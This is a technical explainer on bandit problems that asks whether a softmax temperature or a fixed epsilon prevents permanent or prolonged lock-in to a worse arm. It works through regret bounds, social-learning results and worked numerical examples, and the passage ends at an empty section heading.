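# Exploration and exploitation in bandit problems: can a softmax temperature prevent lock-in to early choices?

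## What is a bandit problem, and what counts as lock-in?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among several options and can learn how good each one is only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown payout rates and has to decide which one to play next. William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where each new patient must receive one of several treatments, and Herbert Robbins gave it its standard mathematical form in 1952. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements, and sellers use them to set prices.

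In a simple bandit problem, a learner (a person or a program) chooses between two options, A and B, in each round. A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each option is called an *arm*, and choosing it is called a *pull*. Because rewards are always 0 or 1, an arm's true mean is its probability of giving a 1. Rewards in different rounds are independent, and pulling an arm does not affect its later rewards.

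The learner sees only each arm's *empirical mean*, the average of the rewards that arm has given so far, not the true means of 0.6 and 0.5. Even after twenty pulls of each arm, B's empirical mean is higher than A's about one time in five.

The difference between the best arm's true mean and another arm's is that arm's *gap*, written $\Delta$. Here B's gap is 0.1. The number of rounds, $T$, is the *horizon*. *Regret* is the expected reward that the learner gives up over those $T$ rounds by not pulling the best arm every time. Each pull of an arm costs that arm's gap on average, so, with $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the learner pulls arm $a$,

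$$R(T) = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

A's gap is zero, so regret in the example is 0.1 times the expected number of pulls of B. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always pulls B has a regret of 100, and one that tosses a coin every round has a regret of 50. The formula uses true means instead of actual payouts because payouts are noisy. For example, 1,000 pulls of A bring in 600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that noise of this size would hide the regret, which can be as small as the logarithm of $T$.

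### Why the learner has to explore

After pulling B, the learner has one more observation of B and nothing new about A. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, and not every repeated-choice problem has it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) compares three cases. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns nothing about the others. A shop that makes a sale at one price also learns that the customer would have bought at any lower price. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did that day.

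The news site has one pull per round. It can *exploit*, pulling the arm that looks best on present evidence, or *explore*, pulling another arm to improve the evidence. The investor does not face this conflict, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose the learner saw the rewards of both A and B in every round and always chose the arm with the larger total so far, tossing a coin when they were level. A's lead over B rises by one with probability 0.3 (A gives a reward and B does not), falls by one with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays the same. Over an endless run, the totals are level for ten rounds on average and B is ahead for twenty. The learner therefore picks B on average 25 times in all, and its regret never exceeds 2.5, however large $T$ becomes.

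Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018) proved a general result of the same kind in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. Hedge sees every option's loss and weights each option exponentially according to its past losses. With $M \geq 3$ options, its regret stays below $(4 \ln M + 25)/\Delta$, which does not depend on $T$.

Under bandit feedback, some of the learner's errors no longer correct themselves. If it overrates B, it pulls B and the new rewards bring the estimate down, but if it underrates A, it stops pulling A and the estimate stays where it was. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) likewise attribute the failure of always picking the current leader in bandit problems to partial feedback, rather than to the data arriving one round at a time.

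### How fast regret grows

Researchers judge a bandit learner mostly by how its regret grows with the horizon $T$. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner keeps losing at a fixed rate. *Sublinear* regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Logarithmic* regret is a particularly slow kind of sublinear growth, in which each tenfold increase in $T$ adds the same amount of regret.

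Logarithmic growth is also the best that any sensible learner can hope for. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985. Their bound covers *consistent* learners, those whose expected pulls of every worse arm grow more slowly than any power of $T$, on every problem in the class under study. The condition excludes cheats such as the rule "always pull A", which has zero regret here and linear regret as soon as the two arms swap places. For rewards of 0 or 1, a consistent learner must pull each worse arm $b$ often enough that

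$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_b(T)]}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_b,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln q\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr],$$

where $\mu_b$ is the arm's true mean and $\mu^*$ the best arm's. The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one reward carries, on average, that the arm's mean is $p$ and not $q$. In words, exploration of every worse arm has to go on for ever, at a rate at least proportional to the logarithm of time, and the harder the arm is to tell from the best one, the more pulls it needs. For other kinds of reward the same inequality holds with a different denominator. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives the general form, in which the denominator is the smallest divergence from the arm's reward distribution to any permitted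 distribution with a mean above $\mu^*$.

The proof, in the version Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present, compares two worlds. In the real one, A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. In the other, A is the same but B pays slightly more often than A. Only pulls of B can distinguish the two worlds. If the learner pulls B so seldom that its evidence against the second world is less than, say, $0.9 \ln T$, then the same run of play would occur in the second world with at least about $T^{-0.9}$ times its probability in the real one. In the second world, that run neglects the better arm for almost all $T$ rounds, so the expected number of wasted rounds there is at least of order $T \cdot T^{-0.9} = T^{0.1}$, which grows faster than consistency allows. The learner must therefore keep pulling B until the evidence reaches about $\ln T$.

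For the running example, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$ is about 0.0204, so the learner has to pull B at least about $49 \ln T$ times, for a regret of about $4.9 \ln T$. Each tenfold increase in the horizon requires about 113 more pulls of B, which is roughly one pull in 200 around round 10,000 and one in 20,000 around round one million. If B's reward probability were 0.59, the gap would be a tenth as large, and the learner would need about $4,800 \ln T$ pulls of B, a hundred times as many, with ten times the regret.

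The table compares that rate with two kinds of linear regret. The middle column shows a hypothetical learner that already favours A but pulls B every tenth time.

| Rounds | Always B | B one round in ten | $4.9 \ln T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 68 |

At 1,000 rounds, the linear learner in the middle column has less regret than the logarithmic rate predicts, but it later falls far behind. The Lai–Robbins bound describes the limit of very long runs and can be badly off before that. At $T = 100$, the formula would require 226 pulls of B, more than there are rounds. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves that regret starts out almost linear, while the learner has too few observations to tell the arms apart, then passes through a transition, and becomes logarithmic only in a last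 phase that many applications may never reach.

A second lower bound grows faster than the logarithm. For any strategy and any horizon $T$ greater than $K$, some problem with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1 forces a regret of at least about $\sqrt{KT}/20$. This is compatible with logarithmic regret because the hardest problem is chosen after $T$ is fixed, and its gap shrinks as $T$ grows. If the arms stay at 0.6 and 0.5 as the run gets longer, logarithmic regret is attainable.

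### Three rules for choosing an arm

The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest empirical mean. Epsilon-greedy pulls a uniformly random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy arm otherwise. Softmax, also called the Boltzmann rule, pulls arm $a$ with probability

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(s_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(s_b/\tau)},$$

where $s_a$ is the arm's score, most simply its empirical mean, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*: the higher it is, the closer the choice comes to random, and the lower it is, the closer to greedy. Some authors write the same rule with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\tau$.

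### Permanent, prolonged and self-reinforcing lock-in

People mean quite different things when they say that a learner has "locked in" to its early choices, and much confusion about temperature comes from not distinguishing these meanings.

*Permanent lock-in* means that, with some positive probability, the learner pulls the best arm only finitely many times, even if it runs forever. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) gives an example that fits A and B. If A gives no reward on its only trial and B has given a reward at least once, a greedy learner never goes back to A, because A's estimate stays at zero while B's stays above it. Permanent lock-in always means linear regret, because in a fixed share of runs the learner loses the gap in almost every round. A learner can also have linear regret without lock-in, like the one in the middle column of the table, which pulls A nine times out of ten.

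*Prolonged lock-in* means that the learner would eventually return to the best arm, but not within the time that matters. For example, a clinical trial might turn away from the better drug after a few unlucky patients, and would return to it only after the last patient has enrolled. Even excellent algorithms can lock in this way. A consistent learner cannot lock in permanently, since its regret would then be linear, but *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that algorithms that meet the Lai–Robbins bound exactly still have rare and very bad runs. For many kinds of continuous reward, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, up to regrets proportional to the horizon.

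They also found that such runs come from the lopsided feedback described above. For the learner to spend most of $T$ rounds on B because it overrates B, B would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a number of pulls proportional to $T$, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in $T$. For the learner to do so because it underrates A, A needs to give only some multiple of $\ln T$ unusually poor rewards near the start, and the probability of that shrinks only as a power of $T$.

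Long stretches on B are somewhat less likely when rewards are 0 or 1. For A and B the exponent in Fan and Glynn's formula is $\ln 0.4 / \ln 0.5$, or about 1.32, so a stretch on B ten times as long is roughly one-twentieth as likely, compared with one-tenth under the $1/x$ law. The exponent approaches 1 as the two arms' average rewards get closer. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of reward. It also traces the fragility to tuning for the best average regret, because an algorithm tuned this way explores just enough to achieve that average and has little margin for a bad start.

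In a *self-reinforcing outcome*, early choices shift later rewards or data in their own favour. If a music service happens to promote one of two equally good songs, that song gains an audience and eventually becomes more popular. The basic bandit model excludes this by assuming that pulling A or B changes neither arm's payout rate. Without this assumption, even regret is hard to interpret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out this problem for games against an opponent who reacts to the player. Regret compares the player's winnings with those of a single fixed arm, but always playing that arm would have led to different rewards.

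What a temperature can do depends on the kind of lock-in. It prevents permanent lock-in if the rule gives the neglected arm enough chances, over an endless run, that the learner is sure to return to it. The learner may still stay on B for longer than anyone is willing to wait, so for prolonged lock-in it also matters how long the return takes and how much reward is lost on the extra pulls. With the promoted song, the learner's estimates may be accurate by the time anyone checks them, in which case further exploration would find no mistake to correct.

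## How does a learner that never explores get stuck?

A greedy learner never tries A again if A gives no reward on its only trial and B has given a reward at least once. If the learner starts with one trial of each arm, A gives no reward and B gives a reward in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs.

The learner can also lock in to B when both first rewards are 0, which again has probability 0.2. It then breaks the tie at random each round until one arm gives a 1, and never leaves that arm afterwards. B gives the first 1 with probability 5/11, which adds about 0.09 to the probability of lock-in. The learner therefore locks in to B permanently in at least 29% of runs, before counting those in which both arms began with a 1. Regret grows by at least 0.029 per round, or 29,000 over a million rounds, compared with 68 at the Lai–Robbins rate.

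A learner that never explores gets stuck because of the lopsided feedback described earlier, which corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Suppose B's estimate is an accurate 0.5 and A's is 0.3 after a bad start. A few dozen pulls of A would probably correct its estimate, but the learner keeps pulling B, whose estimate stays near 0.5. Economists call this permanent lock-in *incomplete learning*.

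### More data at the start

A learner that tries each arm more often before turning greedy can still get stuck. With ten trials each, A gives only zeros in about one run in 10,000, but the learner also abandons A for good if A's average ends up so low that B's average never falls to the same level. A pays four times or fewer in ten trials with probability 0.166, which leaves its estimate at 0.4 or below. B's average then stays above 0.4 from the tenth pull onwards with probability of about 0.48. This is quite likely because B's average is heading for 0.5 and each new reward moves it less than the one before. The arms' rewards are independent, so the learner never goes back to A in at least 0.166 × 0.48, or about 8%, of runs.

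*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a general theorem, with online reviews in mind. Customers arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier choice and its reward, picks one of two products, and adds a new reward to the record. Nobody tries a product for the benefit of later customers. The record starts with $N_0$ samples of each product. If every customer picks the product with the higher empirical mean (the paper calls such agents *unbiased*), the crowd behaves exactly like a single greedy learner.

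Provided that the true means are not too close to 0 or 1, the probability that no customer ever picks the better arm is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-c_2 N_0 \Delta^2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend only on how close the means may come to 0 and 1. The proof sets a threshold slightly below B's true mean, at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. It then bounds the chance that A's starting average is below the threshold, which gives the exponential factor, and the chance that B's average never falls below it, which is proportional to the distance and gives the factor $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. For B, the authors construct a quantity from B's rewards whose expected value never changes and which would have to become large if B's average ever dipped under the threshold. A standard result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of that.

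The effect of the gap depends on $N_0\Delta^2$. With 1,000 samples of each arm, means of 0.6 and 0.5 leave B ahead about three times in a million, while means of 0.6 and 0.59 leave it ahead about one time in three. When the gap is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the bound hardly depends on it, and a hundred times as much starting data makes the bound only ten times smaller. The paper's introduction describes the failure probability as scaling with the gap, but in the theorem's corollary the regret scales with it, growing at least like $\Delta T/\sqrt{N_0}$ when the gap is small. A learner that knew the gap could collect enough data at the start and then safely turn greedy, but the gap is one of the things it is trying to learn.

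Extra arms can make the problem worse. If one arm is best and the others are all worse by the same small amount, the learner can get stuck on any of the worse arms, and the lower bound on its probability of failure rises in proportion to their number until it reaches one half.

Agents that never explore can get stuck even if they start from sensible prior beliefs. Suppose they share a prior, update it correctly and always pull the arm with the higher expected mean. Under the prior, arm 1 has an expected mean of 0.6 and arm 2 of 0.5. The expected difference changes as data come in, but its average over all possible futures stays at 0.1, even if we stop each future when an agent first chooses arm 2. At that moment the expected difference must be zero or negative, and in the futures where nobody ever tries arm 2 it is at most 1. The average can therefore be 0.1 only if the probability that nobody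 ever tries arm 2 is at least 0.1. If the prior gives some density to every combination of means, arm 2 is the better arm in a fixed share of those cases, so regret, averaged over the prior, grows linearly.

### Agents who allow for uncertainty

Real customers do not take averages at face value, so Banihashem and colleagues let an agent who has seen $n$ samples of an arm value it at any number within $\sqrt{w/n}$ of its empirical mean. Here $w$ is a constant that sets the width of this confidence band. At $w = 2$, the band contains the true mean at least 96% of the time for any given $n$. Optimists use the top of the band and pessimists the bottom. Others favour one arm, give more weight to recent rewards or pick a value from the band at random.

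None of this prevents lock-in. For every fixed $w$, and given enough starting samples, the better arm gets no pulls at all with a probability of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+w}{N_0}}\; e^{-C(w + N_0\Delta^2)}.$$

This falls exponentially as $w$ grows but does not depend on the number of rounds, so regret is linear. (With fewer starting samples, the slightly weaker result is that the better arm gets at most a fixed number of pulls.) The agents get stuck because A's band stops shrinking when they stop pulling A, and it stays centred on a poor average. Once the top of that band is below the bottom of B's, no agent can choose A, not even one that picks values at random. The UCB algorithm avoids this by letting $w$ grow with the logarithm of the horizon. The theorem does not cover epsilon-greedy or softmax with a fixed temperature, because they leave A some chance of being chosen in every round,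 however far apart the estimates are.

Pessimism in any amount gives the same lower bound as plain greed. Optimism helps, even when only a few agents have it. Suppose each agent is an optimist with probability $q$, and the rest behave in any way the band allows. Regret is then at most of the order of

$$T e^{-cw}\,\Delta\bigl(1+\ln(1/\Delta)\bigr) + \frac{w}{q\Delta}.$$

Unless the early rewards are very misleading, optimists can pull B only about $64w/\Delta^2$ times before its band becomes too narrow to reach A's. After that, every optimist pulls A. Once A has about as many samples, its band is narrow too, and the other agents can see from the shared record that A is better. If one agent in twenty is an optimist, this takes about twenty times as long as it would if all were, but it has to happen only once. The first term of the bound is still linear in $T$, so a few mildly optimistic agents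 make failure rarer but do not eliminate it. For logarithmic regret, the optimists' $w$ has to grow like $\ln T$.

The paper also reports simulations of 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, first with mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 for the two arms, then with 0.51 and 0.49. For each round $t$, it gives the share of runs in which the agents pulled only the worse arm from $t$ to the end, called a *suffix failure*. Failures were common, and more so as the agents went from optimistic through greedy to pessimistic. They were rarer with wider optimistic bands, so those runs were lengthened to 10,000 rounds to make failures more visible. Also counting runs with a few late pulls of the better arm as failures would have changed the figures little. Simulations of this length cannot distinguish permanent lock-in from prolonged lock-in, so only the theorem shows that some of these runs would never recover.

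### Agents who explore for their own benefit

All of these agents choose once and leave, so they gain nothing from exploring. Someone who tries several prompts on an AI system, or shops repeatedly on the same site, has a reason to experiment. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether such self-interested exploration is enough overall. In their model, each agent makes $m$ choices in a row, sees the whole record and plans those choices optimally, given a prior. Each of the two arms pays 0 or 1, each pull has a small cost, and agents can skip a turn.

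For any fixed $m$, the agents still give up on the better arm with positive probability, and regret averaged over the prior is linear if the cost is small enough. For example, if $m = 5$ and the agents start with a uniform prior over A's mean, they estimate it at $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ after $s$ successes and $f$ failures. If A's first five pulls all fail, the estimate is 1/7. A new agent has five choices, so at most four results from A can guide a later choice, and even four successes would raise the estimate only to 5/11, or about 0.45. As long as the agents' estimate of B stays above that, nobody tries A again. If A's true mean is 0.6, the probability that its first five pulls all fail is about 1%.

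The proven lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, but how the actual probability behaves is an open question. The result holds whether agents care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one, but it depends on the cost of a pull and the option to skip. Without the option to skip, an agent who wants just one success doesn't care which arm it pulls after getting one. If such agents then choose at random, they explore without losing anything, and the group finds the better arm.

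### When greedy choice works

In all these models, pulling B reveals nothing about A, but it can if the learner knows how the arms are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a greedy learner that has a list of possible reward functions, each assigning a mean reward to every arm. In each round, the learner finds the function that best fits the data and pulls the arm with the highest mean under that function.

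Suppose the learner knows that the means of A and B add up to 1.1. If it gets stuck on B for a while, it learns that B's mean is 0.5, so A's must be 0.6, and it switches. A problem is *self-identifiable* if, for every inferior arm, knowing that arm's true mean is enough to show that it is not the best. Without the rule about the sum, the learner can never exclude, by pulling only B, a world in which A's mean is 0.3 and B's is 0.5. Such a world is called a *decoy* because the arm the learner is stuck on has the same mean as in reality but is the best one.

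For finite lists of reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues proved that every problem falls into one of these two cases. If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever the starting data. If there is a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive probability of staying on the decoy's arm forever, though their lower bound on that probability can be tiny. The successes have little to do with greedy choice itself, since any algorithm has sublinear regret on a self-identifiable problem if it avoids each arm once it knows the arm's mean and knows that the arm is inferior.

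Decoys often exist even when the learner knows the form of the rewards. Suppose each arm is a pair of switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of the settings with unknown weights. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.1, the best arm is (+1, +1), with a mean of 0.7, while (+1, −1) has a mean of 0.5. But (+1, −1) would also have a mean of 0.5 if the weights were 0.3 and −0.2, and it would then be the best arm, so it is a decoy. Decoys have been found for almost all linear problems of this kind, and for almost all problems in which the reward is a polynomial in the arm or in which similar arms have similar rewards.

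A greedy learner is less likely to get stuck when circumstances vary between choices. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees information before each choice, such as the features of the articles it could show that day. If rewards are a weighted sum of these features, and the features vary independently across arms and in every direction, a greedy learner's choices produce data varied enough to estimate the weights. Very small variations are enough for sublinear regret. Greedy learning fails in almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar contexts give similar rewards, because data from one context then reveal little about distant ones.

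Greedy choice can also work when there are very many good arms. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier proofs that regret is sublinear in some such cases, for example when there are far more than $\sqrt{T}$ arms and their means are drawn uniformly at random. The learner still drops arms after an unlucky start, quite possibly including the best one. But so many others are nearly as good that one of them is likely to keep a high average, and getting stuck on that one adds little regret.

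### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study people and organisations described the same mechanism well before these theorems. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards will not jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). They argued that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and new ones. Apparent caution may therefore result from learning rather than temperament.

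Suppose that B in the running example always pays exactly 0.5. A is still better on average, but a greedy learner abandons it permanently if its first reward is 0, which happens 40% of the time. Now suppose that the steady arm pays 0.6 and the risky one averages 0.5. The learner may pull the risky arm for a while after a lucky start, but that arm's observed average is certain to fall below 0.6 eventually. The learner then settles on the steady arm, so it cannot get stuck on the worse arm in this case.

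Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, lists evidence for the effect from laboratory studies of risk-taking, people's low estimates of how trustworthy others are, executives' decisions and online reviews. If buyers avoid products with bad reviews, those products get few new reviews, so bad reviews last longer than good ones. The paper's main result is that the bias can occur even when people keep sampling an option. Suppose someone takes two samples of an option whose true average is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. They then take ten more if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the expected final average is 1/6. If the first average is −1, the expected final average is −2/3. Over all cases, the expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time.

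The bias disappears as samples accumulate, so someone who keeps trying a disliked option occasionally will eventually judge it correctly. Denrell and March found that people and organisations reject fewer good options when they adapt more slowly or less precisely. However, they also stay longer with poor options.

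## What do a fixed epsilon and a fixed temperature each prevent, and what do they cost?

A learner that uses epsilon-greedy with a fixed $\varepsilon$, or softmax with a fixed $\tau$, cannot lock in permanently, but its regret grows linearly and it can be very slow to return to the best arm.

Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, describe epsilon-greedy as apparently the most widely used simple strategy in practice. They trace it to Watkins, who wanted to model how learning works in the real world. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, trace softmax to Luce's 1959 theory of choice. The learners below apply both rules to empirical means.

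### Why neither rule locks in permanently

Epsilon-greedy pulls the greedy arm with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and each of the others with probability $\varepsilon/K$. With two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the arm that looks worse has a 5% chance of being pulled in every round, however poor its record.

Softmax has a minimum too, though a much smaller one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the empirical means, and an arm's weight $\exp(s_a/\tau)$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\tau}$. The worst case for an arm is an estimate of 0 when every other arm has an estimate of 1, so

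$$p_a \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{1/\tau}} \;\geq\; \frac{e^{-1/\tau}}{K}.$$

If this minimum is $p$, the probability that the learner does not pull arm A in the next $n$ rounds is at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The same bound applies after every later pull of A, so with probability 1 the learner pulls A infinitely often. By the law of large numbers, A's empirical mean then converges to 0.6, B's converges to 0.5, and the rule eventually favours A. Permanent lock-in therefore has probability zero for every positive $\varepsilon$ and every positive $\tau$.

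The formula for softmax's minimum selection probability requires bounded rewards, but the conclusion holds without them. With normally distributed rewards, an arm's average can start arbitrarily low, so no single minimum holds for all runs. Within any one run, though, each arm's average stays between two bounds, so that run has its own minimum.

The argument assumes that the learner keeps a separate average for each arm. A contextual learner often fits one model to all its data instead, and that model may be wrong. The best-fitting estimates then depend on which data the learner collects, which in turn depends on the estimates, so both could keep changing. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that softmax still converges if the temperature is high enough, whereas with separate averages any positive temperature is enough. At a high temperature, the choice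 probabilities change only slightly when the estimates change, so each correction is smaller than the one before.

### Why the minimum causes linear regret

If every arm has a chance of at least $p$ in every round, the learner pulls B at least $pT$ times on average, and regret is at least $p\,T\sum_a \Delta_a$. The guarantee against permanent lock-in and the linear regret have the same cause. Once the estimates have settled, the loss per round is

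$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_a \Delta_a \quad\text{for epsilon-greedy,}\qquad \frac{\sum_a \Delta_a e^{-\Delta_a/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{-\Delta_a/\tau}} \quad\text{for softmax.}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner in the running example loses 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds.

Learning more about the arms does not reduce this loss. Burtini and colleagues point out that an epsilon-greedy learner keeps choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds after it has learned all it needs. Softmax has the same problem. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) consider a softmax learner that knows the means of two arms exactly. It still pulls the worse arm with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$, so its regret grows linearly unless the inverse temperature rises over time.

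A fixed $\varepsilon$ also has an indirect effect, because more exploration gives better estimates. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) separates the two effects for a learner that has to explore at a constant rate because of a privacy cap. With rewards between 0 and 1,

$$R(T) \;\leq\; \varepsilon T + 4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{T\ln T}.$$

The first term is the regret from random pulls. The second is the regret from acting on estimates that are still inaccurate, and it falls as $\varepsilon$ rises. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon = 2\,(K\ln T/T)^{1/3}$, where the bound is $6\,(K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. Someone who knows the horizon $T$ in advance can set $\varepsilon$ to this value, and regret then grows more slowly than $T$ as $T$ increases. If $\varepsilon$ instead stays the same as $T$ increases, the first term eventually dominates.

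### How long the return takes

Suppose A gave no reward on its only trial and B always gives exactly 0.5, so the estimates are 0 and 0.5. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the same unlucky start in one of their proofs. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ tries A again with probability 0.05 each round. Softmax tries it with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5/\tau})$, so the expected wait is $1+e^{0.5/\tau}$ rounds. Once the estimates have converged to 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, softmax still pulls B with probability $1/(1+e^{0.1/\tau})$.

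| Rule | Expected wait until the next trial of A | Long-run share of pulls that go to B | Long-run regret per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 149 rounds | 27% | 27,000 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.05$ | 22,000 rounds | 12% | 12,000 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.02$ | $7 \times 10^{10}$ rounds | 0.7% | 670 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 20 rounds | 5% | 5,000 |

At $\tau = 0.1$, the learner soon returns to A but keeps wasting more than a quarter of its pulls indefinitely. At $\tau = 0.02$, it wastes almost no pulls once it has accurate estimates of the arms' values, but after a bad start it will not discover that A is better in any realistic time.

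No other temperature avoids the problem. Write $W$ for the wait and $S$ for B's long-run share. In this example the unlucky start makes A look worse than B by 0.5, which is five times the true gap, and eliminating $\tau$ from the two formulas gives

$$W = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right)^{5}.$$

For B's long-run share to be 1%, the wait must be $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion rounds. With epsilon-greedy and two arms, the wait is $1/S$, so a 1% share means a wait of 100 rounds.

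The last column of the table does not include what the learner loses while it waits. If the learner starts with one trial of each arm, A gives no reward in 40% of runs. At $\tau = 0.02$, the chance that the learner then tries A again in the next million rounds is about 1 in 70,000, so nearly all of these runs lose the full 100,000. Average regret over a million rounds is therefore at least 40,000, worse than at either of the higher temperatures. At $\tau = 0.05$ it is about 13,000, even though on average the learner needs 1.7 more trials of A, each after a wait of 22,000 rounds, to get its first reward from A. A softmax learner with $\tau = 0.02$ cannot lock in permanently, but after this start it does what a greedy learner would do for all million rounds.

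Softmax recovers much faster from milder bad luck. If the learner begins with ten trials of each arm, A gives a reward three times or fewer in about 5% of runs. With an estimate of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, the expected wait before softmax tries A again is 8 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$, 56 at $\tau = 0.05$ and 22,000 at $\tau = 0.02$. The wait grows exponentially with the size of the error in the estimate, so softmax takes longest to correct the largest errors.

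Softmax explores least the arm that looks worst, and bad luck can make a good arm look worst. It gives an arm with an estimated value of 0 the same probability after one trial as after a thousand, though one trial is very weak evidence. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues regard this neglect of uncertainty as the crucial weakness of softmax. Epsilon-greedy also neglects uncertainty, but this does less harm because an arm's chance of being explored doesn't depend on how far its estimate falls below the best one.

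### Where softmax does better

For the same reason, epsilon-greedy is wasteful when there are many arms. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* criticizes the rule for treating every arm except the greedy one alike, when it may be more sensible to work out which of the promising arms is best and seldom try the rest.

Suppose there are eight arms besides A and B, each with a mean of 0.1. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ pulls each arm at random in 1% of rounds, so in the long run 8% of its pulls go to the eight poor arms. It loses 0.041 per round, of which only 0.001 comes from B. Softmax with $\tau = 0.05$ loses 0.012 per round, giving B 12% of its pulls and the eight poor arms together about one pull in 3,100.

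Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ loses the same amount of reward, but it gives B only 0.3% of the pulls, a fortieth of what B gets under softmax. If A and B were so close that the learner needed thousands of pulls of each to rank them, softmax would be much better. Epsilon-greedy is better after an unlucky start that leaves A with an estimate of 0, below the eight poor arms. Softmax will then ignore A for about 22,000 rounds, while epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ will try it again after about 330. Softmax saves pulls by rarely trying arms with low estimates, which works well if those estimates are right.

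### A temperature needs a reward scale

Epsilon-greedy uses only the ranking of the estimates, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives the same exploration rate whatever the rewards are. A temperature has the same units as the rewards. If a shop switches from measuring profit in dollars to cents, every estimate becomes a hundred times larger, and a softmax learner with an unchanged $\tau$ becomes almost greedy. To keep the same behaviour, the shop has to multiply $\tau$ by 100. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the softmax formula.

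In an example from *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, an arm whose estimate is 2 lower than the other arm's gets about 14% as many pulls at a temperature of 1. If the difference is 0.02, it gets 98% as many. In the running example, a learner with $\tau = 1$ and perfect knowledge of the arms pulls A only 52.5% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Advice such as "use a temperature of 1" or "a low temperature is risky" is therefore meaningless unless one knows how far apart the scores are.

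Knowing the range of the rewards is not enough to set the temperature either, because holding B's long-run share to 1% requires a temperature of about $\Delta/4.6$, and the learner does not know the gap $\Delta$. With $\tau = 0.02$, B's share is 0.7% if the gap is 0.1, but 38% if the gap is 0.01. With two arms, the long-run loss per round is $\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$. It is largest when the gap is about 1.28 times the temperature, and it never exceeds about $0.28\,\tau$, because each mistake loses little reward when the gap is small and mistakes are rare when it is large. Lowering the temperature therefore lowers the worst possible long-run loss in proportion, but the wait after a bad start grows exponentially.

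### The ten-armed testbed

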